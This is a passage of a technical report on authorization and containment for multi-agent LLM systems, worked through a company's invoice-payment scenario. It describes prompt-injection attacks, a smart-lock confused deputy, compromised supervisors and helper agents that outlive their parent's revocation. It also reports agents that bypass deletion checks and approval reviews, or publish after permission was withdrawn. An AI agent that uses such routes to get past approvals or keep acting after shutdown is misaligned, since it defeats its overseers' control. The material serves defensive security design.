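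During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves. When an agent calls a tool, the graph gains an arrow from the agent to the tool, and when the tool returns a result, it gains an arrow back. A message between agents adds an arrow from the sender to the receiver. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the paths in this graph with a set of rules. One of the rules says:

> Refuse the call if a path leads from an unfiltered agent, through any number of steps, to a tool whose sensitivity is above low.

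Ji and colleagues demonstrate this rule in a house with a smart lock. The user installs a search agent from an outside source, unaware that its system prompt contains a hidden instruction to have the front door unlocked before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, so when the user searches for something, it messages the smart-lock agent. That agent is trustworthy and has the right to unlock the door, and the door opens.

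SEAgent's graph contains a path from the search agent to the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocks the call because the search agent is unfiltered and the tool is highly sensitive. A check on only the immediate caller would have let the call through, because the smart-lock agent is allowed to open the door.

An attacker can produce the same message by planting text on a web page that an honest search agent reads. The search agent is labeled "trusted", so the rule above doesn't apply. Another rule covers this case by blocking any path from unfiltered outside content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

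Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent on two sets of attacks and compared it with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates applications and flags tool calls outside a plan:

| Successful attacks | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, theft of data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in a document database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |

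SEAgent did not make the model any harder to fool. Without a defence, 80 percent of the database attacks meant to cause physical harm succeeded. With SEAgent, the model still proposed the harmful action, and the rules had to block it in 79 percent of these attacks.

The table contains no attacks in which one agent misdirects another. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks, so the smart-lock case is their main evidence that SEAgent stops confused deputies. The case is convincing because the result follows from the labels and the rule, but it doesn't show how often someone would get the labels wrong.

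#### What it would cost the company

On a separate set of 214 ordinary tasks, SEAgent completed about as many as an unprotected agent and wrongly refused only two. Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds. These results are weak evidence about groups of agents. Ji and colleagues also ran a benchmark with several agents, but because a language model simulated its tools, they left out the labels and rules and measured only speed and task completion.

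The company would see many more false refusals. Its accounts inbox is labelled as unfiltered outside content, and its payment tool as highly sensitive and able to write. The rule against paths from one to the other would block every payment that began with an emailed invoice, even a genuine one. Because the inbox has the same labels for all its messages, the rule would treat an invoice from a long-standing supplier the same as one from a stranger.

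SEAgent can prompt a person for approval instead of refusing, but then somebody has to approve every payment. That person can also choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. If they chose this for a genuine invoice, a fraudulent one could later take the same path. Relabelling a source as trusted has a similar effect. Both false refusals in the test occurred after an agent had read Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it.

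A more precise rule could help by allowing payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records. SEAgent can enforce such a rule because it can check a call's arguments and applies specific rules before general ones. The gateway already runs fixed rules much like this one. SEAgent would add the most protection for actions that should never follow from an email, such as deleting records or changing permissions.

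Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that the attacker can't interfere with the system while it runs. For their tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a missing label or rule can let a harmful call through. If an attacker changes the system prompt of a supervisor labelled "trusted", the path to the payment contains nothing labelled untrusted, and SEAgent allows the call. SEAgent also can't detect a thief who uses the supervisor's credential from another machine.

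### Keeping the text away from the supervisor

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) takes the other approach. Its system, PFI, divides an agent into a trusted part with full permissions and an untrusted part with few or none. When a tool returns untrusted content, software stores it and gives the trusted part a placeholder such as "DATA1".

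At the company, the supervisor would be the trusted part, and it would see only a placeholder for an emailed invoice. To pay it, the supervisor would ask the untrusted part to extract the account number and get back another placeholder. It could put that placeholder in a payment call, and the software would fill in the real number just before the payment. The supervisor would never see any statement in the email that the director had approved the new account.

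The attacker's account number could still end up in the payment, so PFI adds two checks. It alerts the user if untrusted data is about to enter a call that the untrusted part couldn't make itself, and shows the data, its source and where it is going. It also alerts the user if the trusted part is about to follow instructions found in untrusted text, such as a guide to installing a program.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo tasks, to which they added attacks that supply false information instead of instructions. These are the results with GPT-4o:

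| Set-up | Alerts per task | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 81% |
| IsolateGPT | 0.04 | 72% |
| PFI | 1.49 | 0% |
| Alert before every tool call | 4.11 | 0% |

The zeros depend on how the researchers counted. They counted an attack as failed whenever the user received an alert, because the user might stop it. By that measure, an agent that asks about everything is perfectly secure. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. PFI's alerts are fewer and more informative than ordinary prompts, so people might do better with them, but Kim and colleagues did not test this with real users.

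PFI also made the agent less capable. With PFI, GPT-4o completed 62 percent of the tasks without a successful attack. The unprotected agent completed 81 percent, but only 12 percent without a successful attack. The researchers examined 108 tasks, across four models, that only the unprotected agent finished. In more than half, the model had misused a placeholder. PFI took 63 percent longer on these tasks and used 91 percent more tokens, and it took about three times as long on a set of computer-administration tasks. The delay would hardly matter for supplier payments.

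CaMeL, another defence, fixes the plan before any agent reads untrusted text. According to Ji and colleagues, a privileged model receives only the user's request and selects which tools to call and in what order. A second, quarantined model processes text but can't change the plan. If the director asks for a summary of the invoices, the plan contains no payment and no email can add one, which would stop the attack at step 4 of the invoice path.

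However, an attacker can still supply a value that the plan doesn't specify. Ji and colleagues asked CaMeL to give the user's daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, so CaMeL let the attacker in while following every step of its plan.

Surapani and colleagues place CaMeL among defences that also restrict where untrusted data may go, so a policy on door IDs might have stopped this. Someone would have to write that policy, and it would need a trusted record of the daughter's ID to check IDs against.

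The three designs would treat an emailed invoice with a fraudulent bank account differently:

| Design | Main restriction | Result for the fraudulent account |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tools | Refuses the payment, as it would for a genuine invoice |
| PFI | What the privileged agent may read | Alerts a person, as it would for a genuine invoice |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Which tools run, and in what order | Pays the attacker, unless a separate policy checks the account |

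None of them can tell from the email whether the account is genuine. The company needs a source that the attacker can't write to, such as a supplier record that only people can change. If the payment program takes the account number from that record, the number in the email has no effect.

### No more authority than the originator

Gallo proposes a stricter rule, under which an action may never exceed the authority of whoever originated the request. Let *C*₀ be the authority that the originator attaches to a request, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the authority available at step *i*. Each step may keep or reduce what it received but may not add to it:

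$$C_n \subseteq C_{n-1} \subseteq \cdots \subseteq C_0$$

As in Gallo's definition of the confused deputy, *C*₀ covers the actions the originator is entitled to cause as well as those it may take directly. A program may also use its own authority for its own purposes, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote its statistics file. But Gallo's rule forbids it from using that authority on a target chosen by someone who had no right to cause the action.

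Suppose the director's request lets the agents read the inbox, draft payments, and pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 each at the account on record. The supervisor may have the right to pay new suppliers as part of other jobs, but that right isn't in *C*₀. The gateway therefore refuses a payment to the stranger's account even if the supervisor approves it. This adds one condition to the company's rule:

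$$\text{auth}(c) \;\land\; c \in W \;\land\; \big(x \in O \;\lor\; (x \in H \land c \in S)\big) \;\land\; x \in C_n$$

Gallo proves that a system has to give up at least one of three convenient properties. The first is that decisions depend only on the caller's authority and not on the request's history. The second is that agents may hold authority of their own alongside the authority that comes with a request. The third is that confused deputies can't occur. The company's earlier rule had the first two, so it couldn't rule out confused deputies. Gallo would give up the first, because services usually need some authority of their own.

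*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) adds a restriction on who may carry a request forward. For example, the director could require that only agents run by the finance department handle a payment. Later steps could narrow this condition but not relax it.

#### Testing the assumptions

The proof that confused deputies can't occur applies to valid chains of requests, so the rule's value depends on what makes a chain valid. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the link between one step and the next, and leaves it to others to build that link. Surapani and colleagues describe one candidate, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which starts a record with a person's authorisation and adds a signed entry for each agent's delegation. A system can then reject any action that has no such record. But if a stranger's email leads the bookkeeping agent to draft a payment during a genuine task,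 the signatures will still all be valid.

The model also assumes that requests form a single line, which fits the company's agents poorly. Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks the mail agent for invoices and gives it permission only to read the inbox. If the mail agent's reply counts as the next step in the chain, the authority to pay is lost and no later step can restore it, so the company can't pay any invoice. If the reply counts as data, the bookkeeping agent keeps its authority to pay, but it has read the stranger's text. The rule then protects the company only as far as *C*₀ specifies which accounts the agents may pay. Gallo leaves chains that branch and rejoin to future work.

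A supervisor can also present a stranger's request as its own idea. This starts a new chain from the supervisor's own authority, so the payment no longer has to fit within the director's request. Gallo acknowledges this gap and writes in the later paper that closing it also requires passing every effect through a check and establishing what caused each action. The company's gateway can ensure that every effect is checked. Establishing what caused each action is the attribution problem that Siu and colleagues describe, so the stricter rule doesn't avoid it.

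The rule also can't correct a request that is too broad. If the director tells the agents to "do whatever the invoices require", *C*₀ may include almost anything. Even a carefully written request can allow a payment to a fraudster who is already in the supplier records.

All these methods are harder to use when requests cross between organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company governs all three of its agents, so it can require each one to pass on a task number. If a supplier's agent starts submitting invoices, the company can trace that agent's requests only to the point where they arrived, unless both sides agree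 on a common record.

### When the attacker has full control

If an attacker controls everything the supervisor writes, better evidence and clearer instructions no longer help, because the supervisor isn't using its own judgement. The damage then depends on what the supervisor is permitted to do. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that the severity of a prompt injection depends on the authority available at the time, not on how clever the text is.

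If the bank allows at most *D* dollars to leave the account each day and the company notices after *T* days, the loss from payments is at most

$$D \times T$$

With a cap of $60,000 and three days, that is $180,000. Halving either number halves the limit, and neither depends on the model.

The list of approved suppliers can reduce the loss much further, because the attacker gains little from payments to real suppliers. But the tiers suggested earlier let supervisors change bank details as well as make payments. A supervisor under the attacker's control could replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's and then make a payment that matches the record. The company should give these two permissions to different supervisors or, better, let only people change bank details. In general, each supervisor should be on the list only for the actions its job requires, so the rule needs a separate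 list *S* for each kind of action.

A supervisor that can only approve payments still needs a worker to propose one, but it may be able to get a proposal by messaging the bookkeeping agent, as the search agent did with the smart lock. Workers also have more reason to follow a supervisor than a stranger. The company can make this harder by limiting the supervisor's replies to a decision and a reason from a fixed list. If fixed rules make the decision and the supervisor can only veto it, an attacker can delay payments but can't cause one.

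Gallo's rule limits a supervisor that an attacker controls only if the supervisor has little authority of its own, since otherwise it can start a new chain. Gallo considers it impractical to remove that authority from services in general, but a payments supervisor with one job may not need any. Each payment would then require an open request from the director. The attacker could pay nobody between payment runs, and during November's run could make only payments that the director's request covers, to the accounts on record.

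## When agents create other agents

So far the company has run three agents, which an administrator enrolled before they started work. Many systems also let agents start other agents. In November, for example, the payments supervisor might start a helper to compare forty invoices with the purchase orders. The helper runs for ten minutes and stops.

A fixed whitelist has no entry for the helper, so the gateway would reject the helper's first call. Under the tiers suggested earlier, only people can create agents. This is safe but slow, since the supervisor could finish the invoices itself before someone approved the helper. Letting the supervisor edit the whitelist would be faster but unsafe.

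A workable compromise is to have people approve types of agent in advance. For example, an administrator defines an "invoice checker", specifying its tools and maximum permissions. When the supervisor requests one, the gateway creates a numbered identity that expires when the job ends.

### Three rules for a new agent

The company also has to decide how the helper's rights relate to the supervisor's:

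| Rule | Caller the gateway identifies | What the helper may do |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited identity | The payments supervisor | Approve any payment the supervisor could |
| New identity, same rights | Helper 1 | Approve any payment the supervisor could |
| New identity, narrower rights | Helper 1 | Read the forty invoices and their purchase orders |

An inherited identity brings back the problems of a shared key, here for a helper that only needs to read.

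Giving each new agent its own identity with the supervisor's rights makes the log clearer, but it multiplies the supervisor's authority. If the supervisor may approve $20,000 a day and starts two helpers, each of which starts two more, the seven agents can together approve $140,000 a day. The new identities also weaken separation of duties. A supervisor that may both draft and approve payments, but not approve its own drafts, can draft a payment and have a helper approve it. The gateway should therefore treat an agent and everything it starts as one party when checking that the proposer and approver are different.

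If the helper has narrower rights, its token covers only its job of reading invoices. A misleading invoice can then cause the helper to write a false report, which the supervisor might believe, but it can't cause the helper to approve anything.

Many systems require only that a child have no more rights than its parent. In *L3M*, for instance, an agent that branches off from another gets a grant "no wider than the source's", which allows an equal one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show why this isn't enough. In their example, two successors replace a payment agent that may spend 100 units. Each successor stays within the original limit, but together they can spend 200. Limits have to be divided instead. If the supervisor has *L* dollars of its limit left, keeps *L*₀ and gives its helpers *L*₁ to *L*<sub>*n*</sub>, the gateway should require

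$$L_0 + L_1 + \dots + L_n \le L$$

Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. If one child agent may read confidential records and another may email outsiders, together they can leak the records. Zhu and Wang propose requiring a single grant to cover the whole action, including the data and where it goes.

By contrast, child agents in *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, inherit their parent's tools and relevant context unless the developer changes the setting.

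### What children inherit in OpenClaw

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied what can go wrong once an attacker controls one agent in such a system. They model the agents as a tree with a main agent at the root, where every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, a set of tools for that role, and a set of powers, such as starting or stopping other agents. A child begins with all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. From this model they derive three rules that a framework should preserve:

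- **Memory:** a child can access no more of its parent's memory than its setting allows.
- **Resources:** a child can use only the tools that its role permits.
- **Termination:** an agent can stop only its own direct children, except that the main agent can stop any agent.

They then tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, mostly with its default settings but with command-line tools switched on. They found four classes of weakness:

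| Weakness | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | A child with an unrelated job followed a rule that the user had given only to its parent |
| No control over resources | A child ran a program and set it to start at every login, though its job required neither |
| Memories that drift apart | The main agent's record still described a file as safe after a child had changed it |
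| Termination of siblings | A child stopped another child of the same parent because a user told it to |

These demonstrations show that the failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Cai and colleagues repeated the demonstrations with models from five other vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI), and the failures occurred with all five. They conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the model would not help. This is convincing for memory and tools, because OpenClaw copies the memory and exposes the tools whichever model it runs. It is less convincing for termination, which depended on the model obeying, and for the program, where the researchers first had to get around a model vendor's safeguards.

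Cai and colleagues also examined two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes. Both start child agents only for single tasks and give them a prepared prompt instead of the whole conversation. These choices rule out the termination weakness and limit what a child inherits. However, neither framework ties tools to roles, and a child's information can still go out of date. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the frameworks having fewer features, so it could disappear as the frameworks add more.

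### A manipulated memory behind sound credentials

The memory weakness matters most for a whitelist because better credentials don't fix it. Suppose the supervisor reads an email claiming that the finance director has approved a new bank account for the paper supplier. It then starts a helper, and the framework copies the supervisor's conversation into the helper's memory. The helper has its own workload identity, a bound token and narrow rights, so it passes every check at the gateway. But it treats the copied claim as fact and reports that the account number on the invoice is correct, which looks to the supervisor like a second opinion.

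The copying also hides where the claim came from. The supervisor read it in a stranger's email, but the helper receives it as background from a trusted parent. A system that tracks paths, such as SEAgent, would have to count the copying as a flow of information from the inbox to the helper.

Repairing the supervisor does not repair the helper. If parent *a* starts child *b* at time *t*₀, the child's memory is a snapshot:

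$$m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0}$$

Later deleting the false claim from *m*(*a*) leaves *m*(*b*) unchanged. An administrator who empties a compromised supervisor's memory must therefore also empty the memory of every agent the supervisor has started since reading the email, and of any agents started by those agents.

Cai and colleagues propose labelling each part of the parent's memory and copying only the parts that suit the child's role. They also propose a shared log of anything the parent has withdrawn, which the child would check before acting. They leave accurate labelling to future work. Even accurate labels may not help here, because an invoice checker would probably be allowed to read a claim about an invoice. Starting the child with only its task and the original documents is simpler.

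For tools and termination, they propose a registry, in effect a whitelist that grows as agents create more agents. When an agent starts a child, it registers the child's role, tools and powers, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. Ordinary software checks every call against the registry. A parent can't grant a child anything it lacks itself, and a child can't stop its siblings.

Cai and colleagues explain how the registry would have blocked their attacks, but they don't report testing one. The parent also supplies the child's role, so a compromised parent could ask for the most powerful role it can grant. Restricting parents to kinds of agent that people approved in advance would limit that choice. Because registry entries never change, a child keeps its rights when its parent loses its own, unless something else removes them.

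### A payment that outlives its approver

Suppose the gateway queues approved payments until the bank collects them at 15:00. The company has carelessly given helpers the same rights as the supervisor.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The supervisor approves a $4,200 payment, and the gateway queues it |
| 14:05 | The supervisor starts a helper, which gets its own entry on the supervisor list |
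| 14:20 | An administrator finds that an attacker controls the supervisor, deletes it from both lists and stops its process |
| 14:30 | The helper approves a $9,000 payment, and the gateway queues it |
| 15:00 | The gateway sends both payments to the bank |

The deletion worked as designed, since the supervisor could approve nothing after 14:20. But it did not affect the helper, the queue or the approval from 14:00. At 15:00 that approval is still unexpired and unused, and it matches the payment exactly. The gateway checked the supervisor list when the approval arrived, at time *t*<sub>a</sub>, and not when the payment left, at time *t*<sub>e</sub>. For an approval by supervisor *s*, the company needs

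$$s \in S(t_e) \quad \text{and not only} \quad s \in S(t_a)$$

This stops the $4,200 payment. To stop the $9,000 one, the gateway must also check that nobody has removed any agent above *s* in the tree.

The stricter rule will sometimes refuse legitimate payments. If the administrator removed the supervisor only to install a newer model, its earlier approvals were probably sound, and the new supervisor will have to repeat them. That takes a few minutes, but the delay does far less harm than a fraudulent payment.

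Even after the process is stopped, its actions may still take effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small scripted workflows without a language model. In at least one configuration of every framework, an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, typically because a tool was running in a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. Three frameworks also let an action take effect after they had reported a timeout.

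Five of the frameworks can also pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only its own branch of the work. An action in a parallel branch still ran, so clicking "reject" afterwards could not stop it. With real models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because Khan used tasks that tended to cause the problem, and on an independent benchmark the models mostly took sensitive actions one at a time.

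Khan's fix, SoundGate, sits outside the framework, and every action must pass through it. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses anything that arrives later under that run's number. In the same 1,200 runs, it let no action through during a pause and added about a millisecond per action. But because it cancels by run, a helper with its own run number would need a separate cancellation.

An agent that keeps working after its parent has gone is called an orphan. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports something similar in existing coding tools, where Claude and Gemini leave background processes running. A child can also become out of date while its parent is still running. Zhou and Zhang point out that it may continue after the parent has changed its plan.

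### Stopping the whole tree

The obvious remedy is to remove an agent's descendants along with it. L3M starts with the deepest agent and works up, deleting each agent's grant so that nothing can run under its identity again. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), a parent stops its children and waits for them to finish before it reports that it has stopped.

The order matters because a parent that is still running can start another child while the system is removing the existing ones. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires a revocation to stop new delegated work and to define what happens to operations already in progress. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, revoking a parent's token also disables its children's tokens, which blocks new calls but does not affect payments already in a queue.

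Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure. Every permission traces back to a root, such as the authority that the company gave the supervisor, and each root has a version number. To shut down everything under a root:

1. A central ledger retires the current version, so nobody can issue or pass on new authority under it.
2. Every place where actions take effect, such as the payments gateway, puts up a fence that refuses any call relying on the retired version.
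3. The system accounts for every message that was in transit and every action accepted before the fence went up.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or the evidence is incomplete. A timeout or missing reply never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang tested this with a worker process that had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began:

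| What the controller did | Runs | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | 2 |
| Also retired the authority, with no fence | 1 | 1 |
| Also put up a fence | 2 | 0 |
| The same, after a restart or with an outdated process | 2 | 0 |

These seven cases were among 17 tests, all of which ended as the researchers expected. The actions were harmless records on a local machine, with no bank or other outside service. The tests therefore show that the program follows its design, but not that it would work across real companies. The comparison is still useful because the fence stopped a scheduled action that had gone through without it. In the timeline, the administrator's deletion at 14:20 ended the supervisor's authority but did not add a fence at the queue.

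Removing a whole tree can also stop work that should continue. The mail agent might fetch invoices for the supervisor and also prepare summaries for the finance director. *VERA* (2026) removes a single link between agents and keeps any agent that still has another valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang add that unfinished work must switch explicitly to the other source. Otherwise, the mail agent could finish the supervisor's job under the director's authority.

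Restoring an old version of an agent can also restore authority it should no longer have. If an administrator replaces the compromised supervisor with last week's copy, the copy may bring back its old identity, with rights that someone has since revoked and a spending limit it has already used. In Zhu and Wang's work on self-modifying agents, a restored copy counts as a new agent and gets none of its old authority back. Their program made the expected decision in all 32 test cases under both ways of running it.

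### Checking authority when the action happens

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looks at the last moment before an action becomes permanent. The paper collects 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script. The paper proposes that at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action when it takes effect.

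"Complete" matters because separate checks can combine two bad approvals into one that looks good. Suppose one supervisor approves a payment, and then someone changes the supplier's bank details. A second supervisor approves the payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. A careless gateway asks whether any approval is still in force, and the first one is. It then asks whether any approval matches the current bank details, and the second one does. Both answers are yes, although no valid approval covers a payment to the new account. If *J* is an approval and *i* a condition, the gateway must require

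$$\exists J \;\, \forall i : \; J \text{ meets } i \qquad \text{and not merely} \qquad \forall i \;\, \exists J : \; J \text{ meets } i$$

The check and the action must also happen as one step, or an approval could lapse between them. If one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, the first issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the second uses up as it acts.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the result, after someone had withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. All 12 unauthorised changes went through when the publishing service checked only that the files were unchanged, compared with none under the full check. In 11 of 12 cases where the agents got no warning of the withdrawal, they published to a test system instead, as their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on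 average.

Telling the agents that authority had been withdrawn worked less reliably. With timely notice, GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without timely notice, all five mostly completed the task without authority, even when they could have looked up the change. The company should notify its agents so that they don't waste work, but rely on the gateway to block unauthorised actions.

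The check covers only conditions that someone has written down, so the company must list "the approver and every agent above it still have their authority" as one. The gateway would then refuse both payments at 15:00. If the finance director had separately approved the $4,200 payment, it would still go through.

These measures can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted, and they work only in environments the company controls. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can no longer intervene unilaterally once its agents work in an environment it shares with others. If the supervisor had passed a job to an agent at an outside payment service, the company could ask the service to cancel it. If the service can't confirm that the job has stopped, Zhu and Wang's procedure returns "incomplete evidence", and someone has to phone the service.

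## Measuring whether a second participant is really required

Even when the gateway checks every approval correctly, the company can still lose money if a worker can get the same result without asking. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted a database with a token it found in a file, so no approval rule ever applied. A test of a supervisor rule therefore has to check whether a worker acting alone can get the same result another way.

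Older checks on separation of duties are based on roles instead. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) describes a rule by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri that no group of fewer than *q* users may together hold all the roles in a chosen set. An administrator can check this against a list of users and their roles. The check would miss PocketOS's token, because no list of roles recorded what the token could do.

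*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. It takes a system as actually configured and finds the groups of principals that can bring about each outcome, whatever the roles are called.

### Three measures

The method starts with a list *X* of outcomes, such as "$4,200 reaches the paper supplier's account". Outcomes are results in the world, so requests and approvals don't count. For each outcome *x*, Chen and colleagues look for every minimal group, meaning a set of principals that can bring *x* about but couldn't if any member dropped out. The collection of these groups, 𝒢(*x*), includes the minimal groups from every state that the settings allow, because agents can start and stop while the settings stay the same.

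Let *R* be the outcomes in *X* that at least one group can bring about. System authority is the share of the list that the system can reach:

$$v = \frac{|R|}{|X|}$$

Authority separation is the number of principals that must take part, averaged over the reachable outcomes. If *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest group for *x*, then

$$m(x) = \min_{G \in \mathcal{G}(x)} |G|, \qquad \bar m = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} m(x)$$

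Principal authority measures how much one participant can do. Let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal group for *x* that contains principal *p*. The participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 for one that takes two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal group:

$$a(p) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{d(p,x)}$$

The list of outcomes can contain only the $4,200 payment. The director doesn't count as a participant because they have already asked for the payment, and existing permissions are part of the method's starting conditions.

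| Design | Minimal groups | *v* | *m* | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent can pay | None | 0 | Undefined | All 0 |
| The supervisor pays | Supervisor | 1 | 1 | Supervisor 1 |
| The bookkeeping agent proposes and the supervisor approves | Both together | 1 | 2 | 1/2 each |
| Either of two supervisors can pay | Each supervisor alone | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| The bookkeeping agent proposes and the supervisor approves, but the bookkeeping agent also has the bank key | Bookkeeping agent | 1 | 1 | Bookkeeping agent 1, supervisor 0 |

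Requiring the supervisor's approval raises *m* from one to two and halves the score of whoever could previously pay alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority separation. They use the term authority replication for adding a second supervisor that can pay by itself, which leaves *m* at one and gives the company another agent to worry about. In both cases, an organisation chart would show two agents in charge of payments.

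The company should worry most about the case in the last row. The bookkeeping agent no longer needs the supervisor, so the pair is not a minimal group and the supervisor's score drops to zero, even though every payment through the gateway still goes through the approval process.

A participant can have a positive score even if the outcome doesn't depend on them. For example, if the supervisor can pay alone and two workers can pay only by acting together, each worker scores 1/2, although the supervisor can pay without either of them. The company has to look at *m* to find out whether a payment needs two participants.

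### The 599 outcomes

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They tested 13 configurations against 599 outcomes, which range from reading a password file to deploying software or sending an email. Each outcome has a written definition of success. A deployment counts only if the running application changes, not just the stored code, and a deletion counts only if the target disappears and the files around it remain.

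To establish the routes, they first read the source code of a fixed version of each product to work out what each agent could do and which requests went to a reviewer, and tested any paths the code left unclear. Next, they produced all 599 outcomes in test environments with invented data and credentials. Then, for each outcome in each configuration, they looked for a smaller group that could produce it, and recorded either a working route or why every shorter route was blocked. This gave 7,787 records.

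| Configuration | One participant | Two | Three | Out of reach | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
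| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |

Codex has one approval mode in which the user reviews requests and another in which a model called Guardian does. In both, 279 of the 597 reachable outcomes need a reviewer as well as the main agent. Full Access adds only two reachable outcomes, but it removes the need for a reviewer, so the main agent can bring about every outcome alone instead of 53 percent of them.

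OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing ordinary files with the editing tool, but a single agent can still reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build, the normal working mode. The main agent keeps the command line, which can also change files, and can start helpers that have the editing tool. Gemini's Plan mode takes the command line away, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

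Gemini's optional model reviewer removes no outcomes. In the three modes with a command line, it adds a participant to 541 of the 552 reachable outcomes. The other 11 occur before the request reaches the reviewer. Where Gemini already needs the user's consent, the reviewer is required in addition to the user, so 473 outcomes in Default mode need three participants.

A lower average in the last column does not necessarily mean weaker control. Gemini's Plan mode has a much lower average than Default because Plan can do far less, and most of what it can still do is reading, which needs no approval.

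A working route proves that one agent is enough, but the claim that an outcome needs two participants holds only if every shorter route has been ruled out. The true number for Codex's approval modes may therefore be lower than 279, while the zero for Full Access can't change.

Helper agents often have the same powers as the main agent. Agents that Codex starts generally inherit the main agent's permissions, and each has the same score as the main agent, 0.764. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant for looking through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. When the built-in reading tool is the only way to open files, Explore can open a password file that the main agent can open only with the user's approval. Gemini's helpers vary more. One matches the main agent wherever the command line is available, another can only read, and a third, which answers questions about the program,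 can bring about none of the listed outcomes.

### Checks on requests and limits on resources

Codex checks new commands for forced deletions, which remove files without asking for confirmation. It sends them to the reviewer in the approval modes and refuses them in Full Access. Chen and colleagues found ways to run the same deletion without triggering this check. They also found that OpenCode, which asks the user before a command touches files outside the project, recognised only some forms of such a command. They left complete instructions out of the paper and reported the problems privately to both developers in September 2026.

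| Deletion | Who is needed for a direct request | Who is needed by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Codex approval modes, inside the project | Agent and reviewer | Agent alone |
| Codex approval modes, outside the project | Agent and reviewer | Agent and reviewer |
| Codex Full Access, anywhere | Codex refuses | Agent alone |
| OpenCode, inside the project | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| OpenCode, outside the project | Agent and user | Agent alone |

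The two products differ outside the project because Codex's approval modes have a sandbox behind the first check and OpenCode has none. Much as Jing's did, the sandbox blocks changes to outside files however the command arrived, so an agent that gets past the first check still can't change them.

Other reviews were unnecessary because the agent could achieve the same outcome with a method that didn't need approval. For example, installing a software package triggered a review only because the usual program also wrote to a cache outside the project, and the agent could install the same package without touching the cache. Chen and colleagues found eight such outcomes. A company that counts approval prompts in its logs would therefore overestimate how many outcomes need approval.

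The reviewer can be a route as well. Guardian runs under a "read-only" profile, yet it could bring about 134 outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but 27 changed the state of something other than a file. In one case it cancelled a pending database change through a connection that was already open. Together with its half share in the 279 reviewed outcomes, this gives Guardian a score of

$$\frac{134 + 279/2}{599} \approx 0.457$$

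The same concern would apply to the company's supervisor if it had lookup tools that could also change records. A supervisor that only reads documents and returns a decision does not need such tools.

### How often agents take another route

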